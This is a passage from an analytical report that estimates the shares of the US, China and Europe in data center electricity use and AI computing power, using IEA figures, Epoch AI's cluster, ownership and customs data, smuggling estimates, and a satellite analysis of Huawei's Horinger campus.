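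The rack count gives the IEA's middle figure some support. At the end of 2025 China's racks had a nominal load of about 34 GW. If China met the government's target of 60% occupancy for that year, the racks held equipment with a load of 20 to 21 GW, close to Spencer and Singh's estimate of 19 GW for installed IT equipment in China. China may have missed that target, but the match makes a threefold error in the IEA's count of equipment unlikely. A range of 65 to 140 TWh for China seems reasonable and would put the US share for 2024 between 40% and 48%.

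### Europe's share and its reporting rules

Unlike the US and China, the European Union has a law requiring data centers throughout its territory to report their energy use. Operators must file a return each year for every site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand. The returns, first due in September 2024, include total energy consumption and the consumption of the computing equipment. These figures should eventually allow regulators to calculate PUE instead of assuming it.

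Even with perfect compliance, the returns would give only a minimum for the EU. Data centers below the threshold do not have to report, and neither do sites that serve only defence or civil protection. The threshold probably excludes many corporate server rooms, and the IEA estimates that enterprise sites used almost a quarter of the world's data center electricity in 2025. The public sees only aggregated results, so outside analysts cannot check individual sites. The IEA's 2026 description of its method does not list the EU database among its inputs.

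For now, the EU's share has to be estimated from the IEA's total of 72 TWh for Europe. The UK accounts for 11 to 18 TWh of that, depending on which of IDCA's two percentages is right. Excluding the UK lowers Europe's share from 15% to between 11% and 13%. The EU's share is lower still, because the total also includes other countries outside the EU.

The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The IEA's Base Case projects that installed IT equipment in Europe as a whole will grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 21 GW in 2030, which is far short of tripling and too slow to keep up with the US or China.

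### Idle machines and AI hardware

Electricity figures leave out empty halls and count idle servers less than busy ones. The IEA's tables of installed equipment count idle and busy machines equally, and in them the US has 48% of the world total in 2025, China 23% and Europe 15%. These shares are close to the electricity shares because the IEA assumes similar utilisation everywhere. The tables also leave out empty racks, which can be a large part of a country's capacity when it is building quickly.

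Electricity totals also don't distinguish old corporate servers from the newest AI chips. According to the IEA, accelerated servers used only 15% of data center electricity worldwide in 2024, or about 62 TWh. Even Europe's data centers used more than that in total. National totals therefore can't show whether most of the world's AI hardware was in the US, China or Europe.

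## Estimates of where AI computing power is

Estimates from studies that count AI chips put the US share at 71% to 75%, well above its share of data center electricity use (45%) or hyperscale capacity (55%). Estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%. These studies exclude ordinary servers, so a country with many data centers can have a very small share. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, which has used public reports of large clusters, chip sales, customs records and satellite images.

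### Known AI clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. Each system contained AI chips on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading system. By March 2025 the threshold was about 2,000 H100s, because the leader, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips. The US hosted about 75% of the dataset's total performance and China 15%.

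The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power and is not a random sample. The researchers found systems through web searches, company announcements and existing lists, so those whose owners wanted publicity were more likely to be included. Google says little publicly about where it installs its TPUs, which lowers the American total. Chinese operators also have reasons to keep quiet, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds. Pilz and colleagues suspect that Chinese owners have become more secretive, but they do not think this has hurt their coverage. They consider the overall distribution broadly representative.

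Because coverage is so low, the estimated shares depend heavily on that judgement. If the dataset included Chinese systems at half the rate of other countries' systems, China's true share would be 26% and the US share 65%. If it included them at twice the rate, China's share would be 8% and the US share 81%.

The frequently repeated figure of 39.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for the US cannot describe chips that were running in 2025, because estimates for the entire world are much lower. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world had just over 15 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

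The 39.7 million almost certainly includes sites that haven't been built yet. In Epoch AI's cluster list, twelve of the American entries marked "planned" add up to about 36.6 million H100e. More than half of that is a rumoured Meta campus, which the list rates as unlikely. The sum also counts some chips twice, because the later phases of a site can include the chips from earlier ones. Counted the same way, the United Arab Emirates would have at least 20 million H100e because of one campus planned for 2030.

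### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* avoids the publicity problem by starting from chip sales. It takes the total sales of Nvidia, Google's TPU programme, Huawei and other chip makers, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to get a range for each owner.

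Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%. The total American share must have been higher than 71%, since xAI had about 3% and other American companies, such as CoreWeave, also own chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already put the share under US control at more than 70%.

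Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not include shares by location. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and it counts a chip when the manufacturer records the sale. That may be when the chip reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

The Chinese figure also excludes smuggled chips and depends heavily on the unit. One analysis of the same data, using gigawatts, gives China about 11% instead of 5%. Both figures can be right only if Chinese-owned chips use a little over twice as much power per H100e as everyone else's. That is possible, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of rated AI computing power, and Huawei's chips are less efficient. The satellite evidence below allows a rough test of this explanation.

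### Customs records

Most of the world's advanced AI chips have to cross a border before anyone can use them. Epoch AI's import database, released in October 2026, uses this to estimate where they end up. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, which is necessary because a Huawei chip made and installed in China never passes through an import office. In principle the calculation for each country is:

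chips that stay = imports + domestic production − exports

By this method, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China. This is the best available evidence on location because it does not depend on operators announcing sites or analysts finding them.

Its main weakness is that customs offices record the value of goods in broad categories, and a dollar buys very different amounts of computing power depending on the hardware, as figures in the smuggling report show. China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export controls, and got only about 220,000 H100e, or roughly $82,000 each. In a criminal case over servers made by the American company Supermicro, $2.5 billion worth of hardware came to about 141,000 H100e, or $18,000 each. Using the price from one case to estimate computing power in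 the other would give a result wrong by a factor of more than four.

Re-exports are the other difficulty. If a server enters Malaysia and leaves without a record, the formula continues to count it there. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. At the Supermicro price, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 180,000 H100e.

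That gap shows up in China's own records, but other shipments may not appear in any records. According to press investigations cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Allegations that the rest went to China remain unproven.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total.

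Epoch AI combines two calculations to estimate how much computing power has been smuggled into China. The first starts with indictments and investigative reporting, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted. Epoch AI reduces this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The median result is 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of black-market dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives 700,000.

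The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and lets it range from 10% to 80%. The two calculations give similar medians, which is some reassurance, but both rely on journalism and may include some of the same chips. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had a median of 452,000 H100e, well inside Epoch AI's range.

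If the smuggling allegations are correct, the report's figures imply that smuggling raised China's share of the world's AI computing power from about 5.5% to about 7%. The allegations involve 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which puts that legal stock at around 1.2 million H100e. The world total was about 22 million H100e, which already includes the smuggled chips because they were sold before being smuggled.

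| Smuggled chips in China, end of 2025 | China's total | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million H100e | 5% |
| 290,000 H100e | 1.5 million H100e | 7% |
| 660,000 H100e | 1.9 million H100e | 8% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e | 13% |

Smuggling can therefore explain most of the difference between the 5% in the ownership data and the 10% in the customs data. Accounting for smuggled chips hardly changes the American share, as long as they left from countries such as Malaysia and not from the US.

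A newer claim points towards the high end. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites the writers' own data as showing that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the original Colossus's ratio of about 670 H100e per megawatt, 1.5 GW would be 1 million H100e. With newer chips, it could be 1.8 million. However, the article dates from December 2026, so some of those chips may have arrived after Epoch AI's count stopped.

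### What satellite images show at Horinger

Researchers can use satellite images to check these totals one site at a time. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centers in China.

They started with the cooling equipment on the roofs. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much computing equipment a building can hold. They ruled out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. That left four buildings with cooling for 286 MW of IT load. Water vapour above a tower and the coloured smears that turning fans leave on the images suggested that three of the four were running.

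Cooling capacity sets an upper limit on power use, but some racks are likely to be empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76% and estimates 170 MW for the three working buildings.

Because images of a roof can't show which chips are underneath, Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs supply roughly 80,000 H100e and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, which fairly reflects the many assumptions needed to estimate chips from cooling towers.

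Colossus 2 in Memphis is the world's largest AI data center by computing power, although Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists an Amazon site in New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, as having slightly more power capacity. The figures for Colossus 2, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), are firmer because the site's owner disclosed chip numbers and power in a stock market filing.

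| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger relative to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating IT load | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| AI computing power | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |

Huawei's Horinger site has nearly a fifth of the electrical power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing power. The American site gets about 2.5 times as much rated computing power from each megawatt. Epoch AI does not expect Horinger to catch up soon. It projects that the site will have 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028, or about 400 per megawatt.

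This ratio is close to what is needed to explain the gap between 5% and 11%. If Chinese companies have 5.3% of the world's H100e and need 2.5 times as much power for each one, their share of the power is about 12%. This calculation assumes that Horinger is typical of China and Colossus 2 is typical of everywhere else, which overstates the efficiency of both groups. Many older chips are still running outside China, and Horinger needs only 1.4 times as much power per H100e as the original Colossus, a ratio that would put China's share of power at 7%. The 11% figure is therefore plausible only if most of the world's AI hardware is nearly as efficient as the newest.

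After a broad search of major hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If China had 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, 23 times Horinger's total, much of it must have been in smaller data centers, which are harder to find in public reports or satellite images.

### China's exaflops and Europe's share

China's government publishes a total for the country's AI computing power, which was 788 exaflops in June 2025, according to the 环球网 report that also gave the rack count. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit ones. So 788 exaflops would equal about 400,000 H100e if officials counted 8-bit operations and 800,000 if they counted 16-bit ones.

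Even if the numerical precision behind the official total were known, calculating a share of the world total would require figures for other countries compiled under the same rules and covering the same kinds of chips. Epoch AI counts only leading AI chips, starting from their delivery, while an official inventory may include slower processors and omit hardware that has not yet been installed. If the official total refers to 16-bit precision, it is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of at least 1.2 million H100e six months later.

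Countries other than the United States and China account for 10% of the performance in the 2025 cluster dataset and about 18% in the customs data. These figures include Europe, the Gulf states, Malaysia, Japan, India and others. Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany and France as marginal. Europe's share of AI computing power seems likely to be below 10%, compared with 15% of data center electricity.

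New sites may raise France's share of AI computing power. Epoch AI's cluster list includes plans for the equivalent of about 2.4 million Nvidia H100 chips in France by 2028, which is more than China probably had at the end of 2025. But this figure comes from announcements, with stated megawatts converted into chips, and the American and Gulf plans on the same list are many times larger.

### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

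The ByteDance deal in Malaysia shows how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. It covers 36,000 B200 chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100e, for a total of 90,000 H100e, which is more than Horinger's total. This capacity isn't included in the 5% or 10% estimates of China's share, or in the estimates of smuggling.

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Institute for Progress, December 2026) estimates the nationwide ratio by use at about 8 to 1 in favour of the US. The customs shares give a ratio of about 7 to 1 by location, and the ownership data give at least 13 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. The ratio by use should be much lower than the ratio by ownership, because Chinese companies use smuggled and rented chips that the ownership data do not count as theirs. It is more surprising that the ratio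 by use is no lower than the ratio by location. One possible reason is that American companies also use a great deal of computing power outside the US.

Who uses computing power can change much faster than where it is located. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping these rentals, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Within weeks, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 had fallen and Asian data centers were looking for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If the data centers find those customers, computing power in Malaysia could pass from Chinese to American use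 without the chips moving.
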